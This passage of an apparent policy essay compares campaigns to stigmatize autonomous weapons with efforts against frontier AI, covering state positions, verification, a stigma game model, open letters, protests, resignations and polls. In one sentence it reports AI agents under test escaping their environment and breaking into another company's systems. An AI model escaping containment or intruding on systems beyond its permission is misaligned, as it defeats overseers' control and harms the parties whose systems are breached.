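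Israel, like the United States and Russia, says that existing humanitarian law is enough. ABC Color (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper, reported that these three did most of the blocking in November, mainly because they did not want a future instrument to be binding. Israel makes the Harpy and exports loitering munitions, so strict limits could reduce its sales as well as its military options.

India shares the American preference for guidelines, according to Military Times. It also wants to keep the talks in the CCW. Its rival Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. Pakistan has a much smaller defence budget and would probably lose a technological race, so each government's view of the treaty matches its interests. (Pakistan had also experienced years of American drone strikes, which gave it another reason.)

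### Britain, France and Germany

In November these three proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. The Guardian listed all three among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but NPR counted France and Germany among at least fifty that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Banner and Backbone reports both versions. The conflicting accounts are understandable, since the proposal left open the question everyone else was disputing.

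Britain is closest to the American position. It co-sponsored the American draft articles and, like China and India, supported focusing the talks on definitions in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons but not "partially autonomous" ones, a distinction its defence ethics committee drew in 2021. France and Germany have often acted as brokers. They proposed a political declaration in 2017, and in 2025 they wrote a paper on the "human element" with nine other European states. Britain did not sign it, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

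Governments that take a middle position want rules that the main producers would also accept. Japan's ambassador said in September that the talks should stay in the CCW because it includes the "major players", and that rules should be able to win consensus. This aim is sensible, but it lets the most reluctant producer decide how strict the rules can be.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel also stayed out of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, so part of their refusal is a general reluctance to let others restrict their weapons. Britain and Japan are harder to explain because they joined both treaties but resist one on autonomous weapons. The difference must lie in the weapons themselves, the two countries' alliances with Washington or the political climate.

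### Jamming, speed and the rival

Armies want autonomy in weapons mainly because of jamming and the speed of incoming missiles. The United States said in its 2024 submission that it expects automation to outperform manual control in a growing number of situations.

The campaign answers that its treaty would leave most of these uses legal. A gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that steers itself into a tank would both face limits but no ban. But an army that uses small drones against individual soldiers would lose a real advantage if it could not let the drones find those soldiers by themselves. Military value is therefore a good explanation for refusing a ban on weapons that target people, but a weaker one for refusing any binding rule.

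Ukraine is the best evidence that a government can badly need a weapon and still accept negotiations on rules for it. Few countries have more use for autonomous drones, yet Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol in November, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, which relied on the Guardian. Ukraine may, however, expect any treaty to have little effect before its war ends, and it depends on European governments that want rules.

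A government may also fear that it will obey the rules while its rival cheats. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Neither the United States nor Russia cited this fear in its 2024 submission, but diplomats would not normally say publicly that they expect other signatories to cheat. The American drone programmes are better evidence of the fear, because officials openly justified them by pointing to China's larger forces. In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he was not talking specifically about autonomous weapons.

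Campaigners reply that waiting is dangerous too. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals, criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build autonomous weapons. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch, an Amnesty International official urged governments to negotiate before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". These are good reasons for governments to want rules, but governments would still need a way to detect rivals that break them.

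### Software that can change after an inspection

Autonomy is much harder to inspect than missile silos, which inspectors can count and satellites can photograph. A software update that takes a few minutes may turn a drone that waits for a pilot's order into one that chooses its own targets. Inspectors would have to read the source code, understand how the trained model behaves, and make sure that the army had loaded that same version into thousands of drones and kept it there during a war.

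No army would readily reveal how its drones recognise targets, because an enemy who knew could learn to fool them. When the experts adopted their text in September, Turkey put on record that nothing in it required sharing "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia objects even to an international procedure for states' legal reviews of new weapons, and notes that states have no duty to publish the results.

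Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of ICRAC, the roboticists' committee, proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would record each attack, including the operator's view and commands, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the record (a short code computed from the data) with an outside body. The record would stay secret, but if someone later accused the army of an autonomous attack, the army could show it to investigators. They would recompute the fingerprint, which would not match the deposited one if anyone had altered the record.

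The scheme would protect most secrets and could discourage gradual cheating. But it can't reveal an attack that the army never recorded, and a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the operator had time to think. The United States itself says that automatic logs could make attacks easier to investigate. That makes it harder to defend deleting traceability from the September text, a change Human Rights Watch attributes to pressure from states including Russia and the United States.

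States sometimes accept treaties they can't verify. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and the United States joined it in 2009. But a hidden stock of blinding lasers would not have changed the outcome of a war, while a secret fleet of drones that jammers can't stop might. The difficulty of verification therefore seems a real obstacle to strict limits. It is a weaker objection to rules that would be worth following even if a rival broke them, such as a duty to test a weapon before using it.

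### Definitions and civilian technology

In 2024 the United States said that it had never thought a working definition necessary, but that states wanted different outcomes because they disagreed about which weapons were at issue. Their definitions do differ, since the Pentagon's includes the Phalanx gun and China's covers almost no existing weapon. Reaching Critical Will reported in 2025 that the eight states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" included Ukraine and Japan as well as the main opponents of a treaty, so not every state that worries about wording is trying to obstruct.

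France gave the best answer to this objection, and several delegations agreed. It pointed out that a wide definition doesn't prohibit anything, because states decide separately which of the weapons it covers to ban. Stop Killer Robots said in August 2026 that the experts' text was ready to be a starting point for negotiations. The definition agreed in September won over no leading opponent, so the dispute over definitions probably came mostly from disagreement about what to restrict, though it also gave opponents a respectable way to delay.

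Civilian uses raise a similar problem. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia used an ordinary commercial computer module, and software that recognises vehicles can be used to prevent car collisions as well as to guide drones to targets. Russia opposes any definition that could limit peaceful robotics and AI, and Turkey wants to protect legitimate research.

Campaigners answer that they want rules for weapons, not for civilian research. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a workable model. It prohibits toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, so a factory can make a chemical for pesticides but not for shells. The chemical industry accepts these limits and the inspections that come with them, though software companies would probably resist inspections. The September text no longer mentions design and development, so fear for civilian technology can't explain much of the opposition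 to a treaty about how armies use weapons.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The United States makes the most ambitious argument against new restrictions, which is that they could lead to more civilian deaths. In its 2024 submission, it says that AI can combine readings from several sensors to identify a target more accurately, that it can choose an aim point so that a smaller explosion is enough, and that commanders can wait and learn more before they strike. On this view, if a ban slowed the development of such weapons, armies would go on using older "dumb" ones. The November 2026 paper repeats the argument and adds that state practice supports it. Russia says that autonomous weapons avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, and the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* explains how this fits Moscow's view that the law needs no modernization.

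People make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Machines make mistakes too. In 2003 a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down British airmen. We can't judge which is safer from one accident of each kind, and no army has published error rates for comparable attacks with and without human selection of the target.

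Most of the American examples also don't depend on the machine choosing the target. Better sensors, a more precise aim point and more time to think would help just as much if a person then approved the target. The examples support using AI in weapons, but only weakly support letting a weapon select whom to attack. The argument for full autonomy is strongest in missile defence, where nobody has time to approve each target, and the campaign does not want to ban those systems.

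The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike. An ICRC legal adviser told NPR that the machines do not understand context as people do, so the risk of misidentifying a target is very high. This risk may fall as the software improves.

A treaty could also turn the American argument into a rule by requiring any autonomous weapon to be at least as reliable as the alternative. Instead, the United States and Russia helped remove the terms "reliability" and "predictability" from the September text. They may have thought the words too vague to apply, but governments confident in their weapons' accuracy would have had less reason to object.

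### Resentment of the campaign

Some governments also dislike having campaigners decide which weapons are shameful. Russia says public conscience can't by itself justify a prohibition. In a paper on military AI in general, it calls the Western idea of "responsible" AI controversial and unknown to international law. The United States strongly opposes parallel processes that could undermine the CCW. After the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, the United States has reason to expect that a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would stigmatize weapons it wants to keep.

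Human Rights Watch and its partners reply that independent experts have been essential in clarifying the risks and shaping policy. This is especially true of the early years, when campaigners put the subject on the agenda. But it is unlikely to reassure a government that objects to their influence.

Russia's fight over observers is still a little encouraging for the campaign. A government that did not care at all about accusations would have no reason to hold up a conference over when its accusers may speak. The campaign may have embarrassed Russia into trying to silence its critics, though Russia did not change its policy.

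### Two states and a stigma

A simple example with invented numbers shows what shame can do between rivals. Two states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. A state gains 4 if it builds alone and loses 4 if only its rival builds. If both build, each loses 1, because they have paid for an arms race that left neither ahead. If neither builds, both get 0. Now subtract a stigma cost, *s*, from whoever builds:

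| A state's result | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −1 − *s* | 4 − *s* |
| It abstains | −4 | 0 |

Without stigma, each state does better by building, whether the other builds (−1 instead of −4) or abstains (4 instead of 0). Both therefore build and get −1, although both would do better, getting 0, if they both abstained.

A stigma below 3 doesn't change this. If *s* is 2, both states still build despite the stigma, and each ends up at −3. Above 4, abstaining is always better, and both get 0. Between 3 and 4, each state does best by doing the opposite of the other. With *s* at 3.5, a state whose rival abstains gets 0.5 by building and 0 by abstaining. If the rival builds, the state gets −4.5 by building and −4 by abstaining. Whoever builds first then has the advantage, so a fairly strong stigma could encourage states to rush.

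Suppose that only one state feels the stigma, at a strength of 5, while its rival feels none and builds regardless. The first state abstains and gets −4, while the rival gets 4. If neither felt any stigma, both would get −1. A campaign that succeeds in only one of two rival countries therefore restrains that country and strengthens the other. Officials in Washington could reasonably worry about this, since American companies and voters hear far more from campaigners than Russian or Chinese ones do.

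Stigma is more useful when a treaty has some way of catching cheats, even an imperfect one, because a stigma too weak to stop states from building on its own can then make the treaty hold. Suppose two states agree to abstain, but one builds secretly. The other finds out with probability *p* and builds too. With no stigma, cheating brings 4 if undetected and −1 if detected, or 4 − 5*p* on average, so the agreement holds only if the chance of being caught is above 80%. If a cheat who is caught also suffers a stigma of 2, the average falls to 4 − 7*p*, and a chance of about 57% is enough.

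Real states have several rivals and can build some autonomous weapons but not others. The stigma may also fade as more states build them, in which case the first to do so would be especially damaging to the campaign.

### Which reasons could shame have overcome?

Shaming governments was most likely to overcome the objections they could drop without losing much. Governments have already agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons, and they have restricted chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. They could also easily drop the claim that existing law is enough if a treaty would mostly spell out that law. A government that cared more about its reputation could have stopped raising these objections and started negotiating.

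The countries most open to that kind of pressure are probably Britain, Japan, France and Germany, which gave up landmines and cluster munitions when many of their peers did. Their support would have left the United States and Russia more isolated and made a treaty outside the CCW more credible, but it would not have produced consensus within the CCW.

More shame would probably have made governments that resent the campaign resist it harder. The claim that autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians should be tested against evidence, because if they do make fewer mistakes, a successful stigma could lead to more deaths. If the claim is false, published error rates would weaken it more than another comparison with landmines would.

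Stigma also can't keep a weapon connected to its operator when radio links are jammed, or show a government what software a rival has loaded. The United States, Russia and China would have given up weapons they expect to need only if the stigma had been strong in all three countries at about the same time, or if each had had a fair chance of catching the others if they cheated. The campaign could try to spread disapproval, but inspecting the weapons would have required the governments' consent.

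## Who has tried to attach a stigma to frontier AI development, and with what result?

Campaigners began to organise against frontier AI in 2023, ten years after the campaign against killer robots was launched. Most of them have asked companies and governments to be careful. Fewer have said that building these systems is wrong, and fewer still that the people who build them should be ashamed. Only the last two claims are attempts to attach a stigma, though calls for caution may make a later attempt easier.

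### The open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind *Slaughterbots*, asked developers to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading developer paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

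In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gained a reputation for candour by announcing the danger themselves, whereas campaigners against other weapons and products had usually exposed a danger that the makers denied.

The institute's next letter, in October 2025, was closer to a condemnation. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. They wanted the ban to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. More than 700 people signed at first, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*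 (2025). The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also names the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000.

The signatories called for a "prohibition", the word campaigners use about weapons, but theirs would end once a condition was met. They objected to building superintelligence now, with present knowledge, and did not accuse anyone by name. No government has enacted the prohibition.

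In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within days, employees of the leading developers published a letter of their own. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, Shengjia Zhao.

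The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. It did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting for this reason. The letter avoided the word "pause", did not spell out the worst dangers, and asked only for preparations, so people who disagreed with one another on these points could sign.

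OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so its signatories could hardly have condemned frontier development without condemning themselves. The letter drew broad support largely because it blamed no one. The signatories explained that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The letter may still help to create a norm. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need a way to coordinate. The signatories now know that they are all worried, and each knows that the others know it. Shared expectations start this way, but so far the expectation is that responsible developers should be *able* to slow down, and a company can meet it while building as fast as before.

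Religious leaders were among the signatories of the October 2025 statement. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that safeguards can't keep up with the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. This technical warning is much milder than Secretary-General Guterres's description of killer robots as "morally repugnant".

### Protests and resignations

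PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models by treaty. In February 2026, its British branch brought more than 300 people to march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta and demand that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. It brought hundreds to another march in November. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of its members.

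On 14 November 2026 about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek version of an AFP report, says the organisers had announced rallies in about twenty cities. One placard described AI as a weapon of mass destruction, a comparison campaigners had already tried with killer robots. Five days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, small groups protested in New York and San Francisco. Bond's *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (2026) reports that police arrested a handful of people in both cities. According to Africanews' *US* (2026), the San Francisco crowd chanted "ASI [artificial superintelligence] is not a race, build it at a human pace", so even some of the protesters were objecting to the speed of development.

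These numbers are small for an issue that some participants consider a threat to everyone alive. A Berkeley student at the November rally told AFP that people might barely hear the movement, but that they would hear nothing if it stopped.

People who resigned from AI companies have reached far more of the public than the marchers have. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later with a post that drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped to train models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes this comparison and doubts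 that Coxon's argument explains the difference, since more senior people had made the same argument before.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that many Americans were already angry about data centres by September, so Coxon had a more receptive audience than Hinton. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. The 100 million views are therefore a poor measure of how many people now think worse of AI developers.

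Coxon's own conduct is better evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and shortly before the largest stock market listing in history. He also called on colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). His departure is about as clear an example as one person can give of the third sign of stigma, refusal at a cost.

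But most of the colleagues who agreed with him stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought present models posed little risk but worried about superintelligence, for which he said Anthropic had no adequate plan, though it was "trying its best", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. People in the field had heard such estimates for years and probably found Hubinger's statement honest, but Newport took it as an admission of a monstrous gamble from someone who was going to carry on with the work.

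More than a dozen leading specialists left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over safety concerns in two years, according to the Russian newspaper Podmoskovye Segodnya's summary of a Financial Times report. Roughly a hundred times as many signed the July letter and kept their jobs. They gave up little by signing, since two of the largest employers approved of it.

### Should campaigners shame the staff?

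Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has made the most explicit case for stigma. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023), he predicted that public anger could delay AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) more than the strictest regulation could. If the public came to regard AI research as evil, he argued, researchers would leave for other well-paid work, investors would avoid the companies, suppliers would stop serving them, and governments would agree on laws much more easily. He thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to being admired.

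Two years later, in the forum comment *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, he urged AI safety advocates to start the backlash themselves. Most people condemn anyone who threatens their children, he argued, so an advocate who says that AI companies endanger every child but stays friendly with their staff sounds insincere. He also thought that a decade of polite persuasion had failed. In *Then, what should those people actually do with that knowledge?*, he added that campaigners can't match the companies' salaries but can reduce the status that comes with the job.

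Status seems to be part of the reward for working in AI. *Holly Elmore's Shortform* accuses people in AI safety of caring more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happens to the world. A former OpenAI employee largely agreed, replying that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to mention that everyone might die.

Several people in the same discussions wanted to condemn the work without condemning the people who do it. One was willing to call a company's goal evil and to tell a researcher that his work was evil, but not to call the researcher evil. He argued that people change their minds gradually, and that calling them villains makes this harder. Another worried about condemning someone wrongly, because an apology doesn't undo the harm of being ostracised. Miller accepted that he was polarising people, and thought it better to do so while campaigners still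 had some influence.

An alignment researcher at OpenAI said the tactic would not work on him. Someone in the discussion had already brought up Adolf Eichmann, and the researcher, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, said he would not look forward to talking with people who made such comparisons, whether or not they boycotted him. We should expect the target of a campaign to deny that it affects him. But Goffman's account implies that stigma needs an audience whose opinion the target values, and the researcher's reaction suggests one way campaigners can lose that audience.

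Another objection is that shame works best on people with a conscience. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* addresses effective altruists, whose movement aims to do as much good as possible and includes many AI safety researchers. Its author thinks it is wrong for an engineer with plenty of other options to work on making models more capable, but would still rather have worried engineers on those teams than carefree ones. If stigma drives out the worried ones first, the companies may become less careful without slowing down much. A commenter answered that some of the post's arguments would also excuse someone who designs cigarette advertising.

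The dispute is sharpest over people who join the companies to make AI safer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He had written that this kind of technology had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, responded "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her.

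Defenders of joining frontier AI companies say that employees can do well-funded safety research, influence their colleagues and warn governments. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety work at these companies enables or excuses further scaling. It calls joining their frontier research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

Miller and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that the stigma should fall on people responsible for building AGI and not on those who develop self-driving cars or other narrow systems, though Miller wished for better words to separate the two groups. In practice the blame spreads beyond that target. Shapira relates in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that Elmore has criticised even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. Such a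 campaign may use much of its energy criticising potential allies.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin favours outrage at particular misdeeds. He says it has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because companies fear that their staff will decide "they're the bad guys" and become harder to recruit and keep. He is an advocate judging his own side's work, but the mechanism is plausible. The companies depend on a small number of researchers, and they have a reason to respond to this kind of shame because they can escape it by behaving better.

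### What the public would accept

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about the speed of AI development. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said at about the right speed and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. So did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those over 60, whereas in the earlier polls on killer robots young people were more tolerant than older people.

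About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Far fewer want to end the work altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, as quoted in a comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and that only 5% supported the status quo. The institute described that status quo as "fast, unregulated development", which few people would find appealing.

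None of these polls shows the second sign, that people condemn something even when told it works. Respondents who want to wait for proof of safety have said what would change their minds. The AP-NORC respondents objected to the speed of development, which people can do without thinking the development itself is shameful. An experiment like the one with the two drones in Nigeria could test how people respond when they read that a superhuman system has passed every safety test. Until someone runs one, the polls are evidence of widespread unease, and they give politicians a reason to support regulation.

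### What has it cost the companies?

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a hard test of Miller's prediction that AI developers would lose funding and suppliers. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ten weeks after one of its researchers had accused it of gambling with everyone's lives. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that another $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to buyers including Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom and Micron. Under Miller's theory, these chip companies would shun an AI developer rather than invest in it.

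Some investors had doubts, but about enormous spending and growing debt. Miller wrote about what might happen by 2043, so he could still be proved right. But his theory depends on investors caring about disgrace, and there was little sign of that on the day.

The evidence on recruitment is thinner. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cites a Financial Times report that staff at the leading companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests their models, suffered from stress and burnout, and that some who quit cited moral fatigue. Moral fatigue may well be a mild form of shame. But a former employee of the institute blamed the belief that you are working on the most important problem in the world, which is closer to an excess of prestige than to shame.

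Local opposition to data centres has had the largest visible effect. It blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Lichtenberg reports. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both welcomed the industry before moving to pause or restrict construction. The Korea Times suggests that scepticism about data centres helped the Democrats win the midterm elections.

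This backlash is real, but 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices, and people object to many useful things being built near their homes. Campaigners against superintelligence now have allies who would be satisfied if someone else paid for the power lines. Miller had expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence to cause the anger.

Governments are competing for the technology. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The first sign of stigma, states disowning the technology in words, is therefore missing in the United States and China, where it would matter most.

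Individual politicians have gone further. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has been working on a bill to pause AI development. In November a congresswoman asked how many more engineers would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). She cited the engineers as witnesses to the danger, although Miller would have wanted her to blame them for it.

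### Shame, prudence, liability or competition?

In 2026 the companies themselves delayed models and asked for a slower pace. Some of these delays were hardly voluntary, so they are not evidence that the companies felt ashamed. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI put off the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it to have similar capabilities, Fortune reported.

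OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is more interesting, because the company cited safety concerns and had competitors ready to take its customers. The decision looks mostly like prudence. Recalling a car with bad brakes doesn't imply a moral objection to cars, and OpenAI did not renounce building more capable models. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation would also have been a reason to cancel. The fifth sign is still missing, since no leading developer is known to have given up a model it considered safe, legal and profitable because releasing it would look bad.

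The leaders' appeals for a slower pace are consistent with competition between their companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that AI may need to slow down, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. As with military contracts, a chief executive can sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to be the first to adopt it. According to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and he backed a similar appeal by Amodei in September.

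The investor Michael Burry had a more cynical explanation, that executives were talking up their companies before selling shares. Warning that a product might overwhelm humanity makes it sound powerful. Anthropic's share price is consistent with his theory, but OpenAI postponed its listing, and Amodei had been warning about AI for years before he had any shares to sell to the public.

Under a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted, as Wiblin describes it, the Commerce Secretary could halt the training of a model only by personally convincing a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override most state AI safety laws. If Wiblin's description is fair, Anthropic publicly asked for the ability to slow down while privately proposing a power that would be very hard to use. The company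 did have reason to distrust officials with broad powers, since the Pentagon had just used such powers against it over its contract limits.

The companies' excuses come closest to shame. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". The July signatories pointed to competitive pressure. Both excuses belong under the fourth sign, as does the plea of necessity by Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. Amodei, however, turned the excuse into a boast. Before ringing the Nasdaq bell, he said that if Anthropic showed it could make the right choices on safety and still be "an incredibly successful company", others would be inspired to follow. He called this a "race to the top". In Adler-Nissen's terms, he accepts the critics' standard and claims to meet it better than his rivals.

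In September the main companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal and external reviews of their work without having to admit any wrongdoing. President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation because he wants to keep America's lead over China. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats to do better and 21% the Republicans, so neither party yet has much to gain from making the AI race seem shameful.

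## Which parts of the weapons record carry over to frontier AI?

Campaigners against frontier AI have borrowed from weapons campaigners, but their target is very different. The table compares the two targets on the features that mattered most in the weapons campaign, and the last column gives a judgment on whether each feature makes frontier AI harder or easier to stigmatize than autonomous weapons.

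| Feature | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Stigma on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A function that software can switch on or off | A level of ability that keeps rising | Harder |
| Visible victims | Few confirmed | Few so far, and the worst harm is a forecast | About the same |
| Civilian value | Little, except for the components | Very large | Harder |
| Producers | Dozens of countries, many small firms | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier |
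| Detection | Software inside a drone | Chips, power supplies and data centres | Easier |
| Prestige | Growing among arms makers, contested elsewhere | High | Harder |
| Who decides | Armies | Companies, with governments increasingly involved | Easier for now |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly enemies and bystanders | Possibly everyone, including the builders | Easier |
| Experts | Mostly opposed, and few of them built weapons | Many are alarmed and build it anyway | Mixed |

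Civilian value and prestige probably outweigh the other rows at present, because they determine how much a government or a researcher gives up by joining in the disapproval.

### Useful, admired and hard to define

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons can cause far more suffering. They attribute this to the unique political value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control works best on weapons that aren't especially valuable.

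By that reasoning, frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to gas. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so a government that gave it up would also give up an unknown number of later weapons. Companies also earn money from frontier models in peacetime. A bank that disapproves of autonomous weapons can sell its shares in an arms company, but it may well use a frontier model to write its reports. People sometimes condemn things they use every day, but they rarely shun the suppliers.

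*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds that chemical and biological weapons carry strong taboos and nuclear weapons carry a mixture of stigma and prestige, whereas leading in AI brings prestige and makes restraint look weak. This still describes Washington and Beijing well, but it fits AI companies less well than it did, since several of their leaders have called for a slower pace without any obvious loss of standing. However, none of them has yet had to fall behind a rival in order to slow down.

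Both campaigns lack a clear line between what to ban and what to allow, and the problem is worse for frontier AI. Armies have complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow some uses, partly because a simple rule makes a weapon easier to stigmatize. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Campaigners have therefore targeted superintelligence, which sounds like a distinct thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid its parties to develop superintelligence "by any means". Because somebody might create it by accident, the draft would also put weaker systems and the chips that could lead to it under international supervision.

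In practice, such a rule needs a numerical threshold, like a limit on the computation a developer may use to train a model. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that the United States revised its threshold for a supercomputer six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. A treaty body can update a threshold in the same way, but it is hard to make people feel disgust at a number.

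Rules can also fail by covering only one way of building or using a technology. Before the First World War, states had banned only poison gas delivered by projectiles, so the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed. A limit on the size of training runs could fail in the same way if developers learned to get the same abilities from smaller ones.

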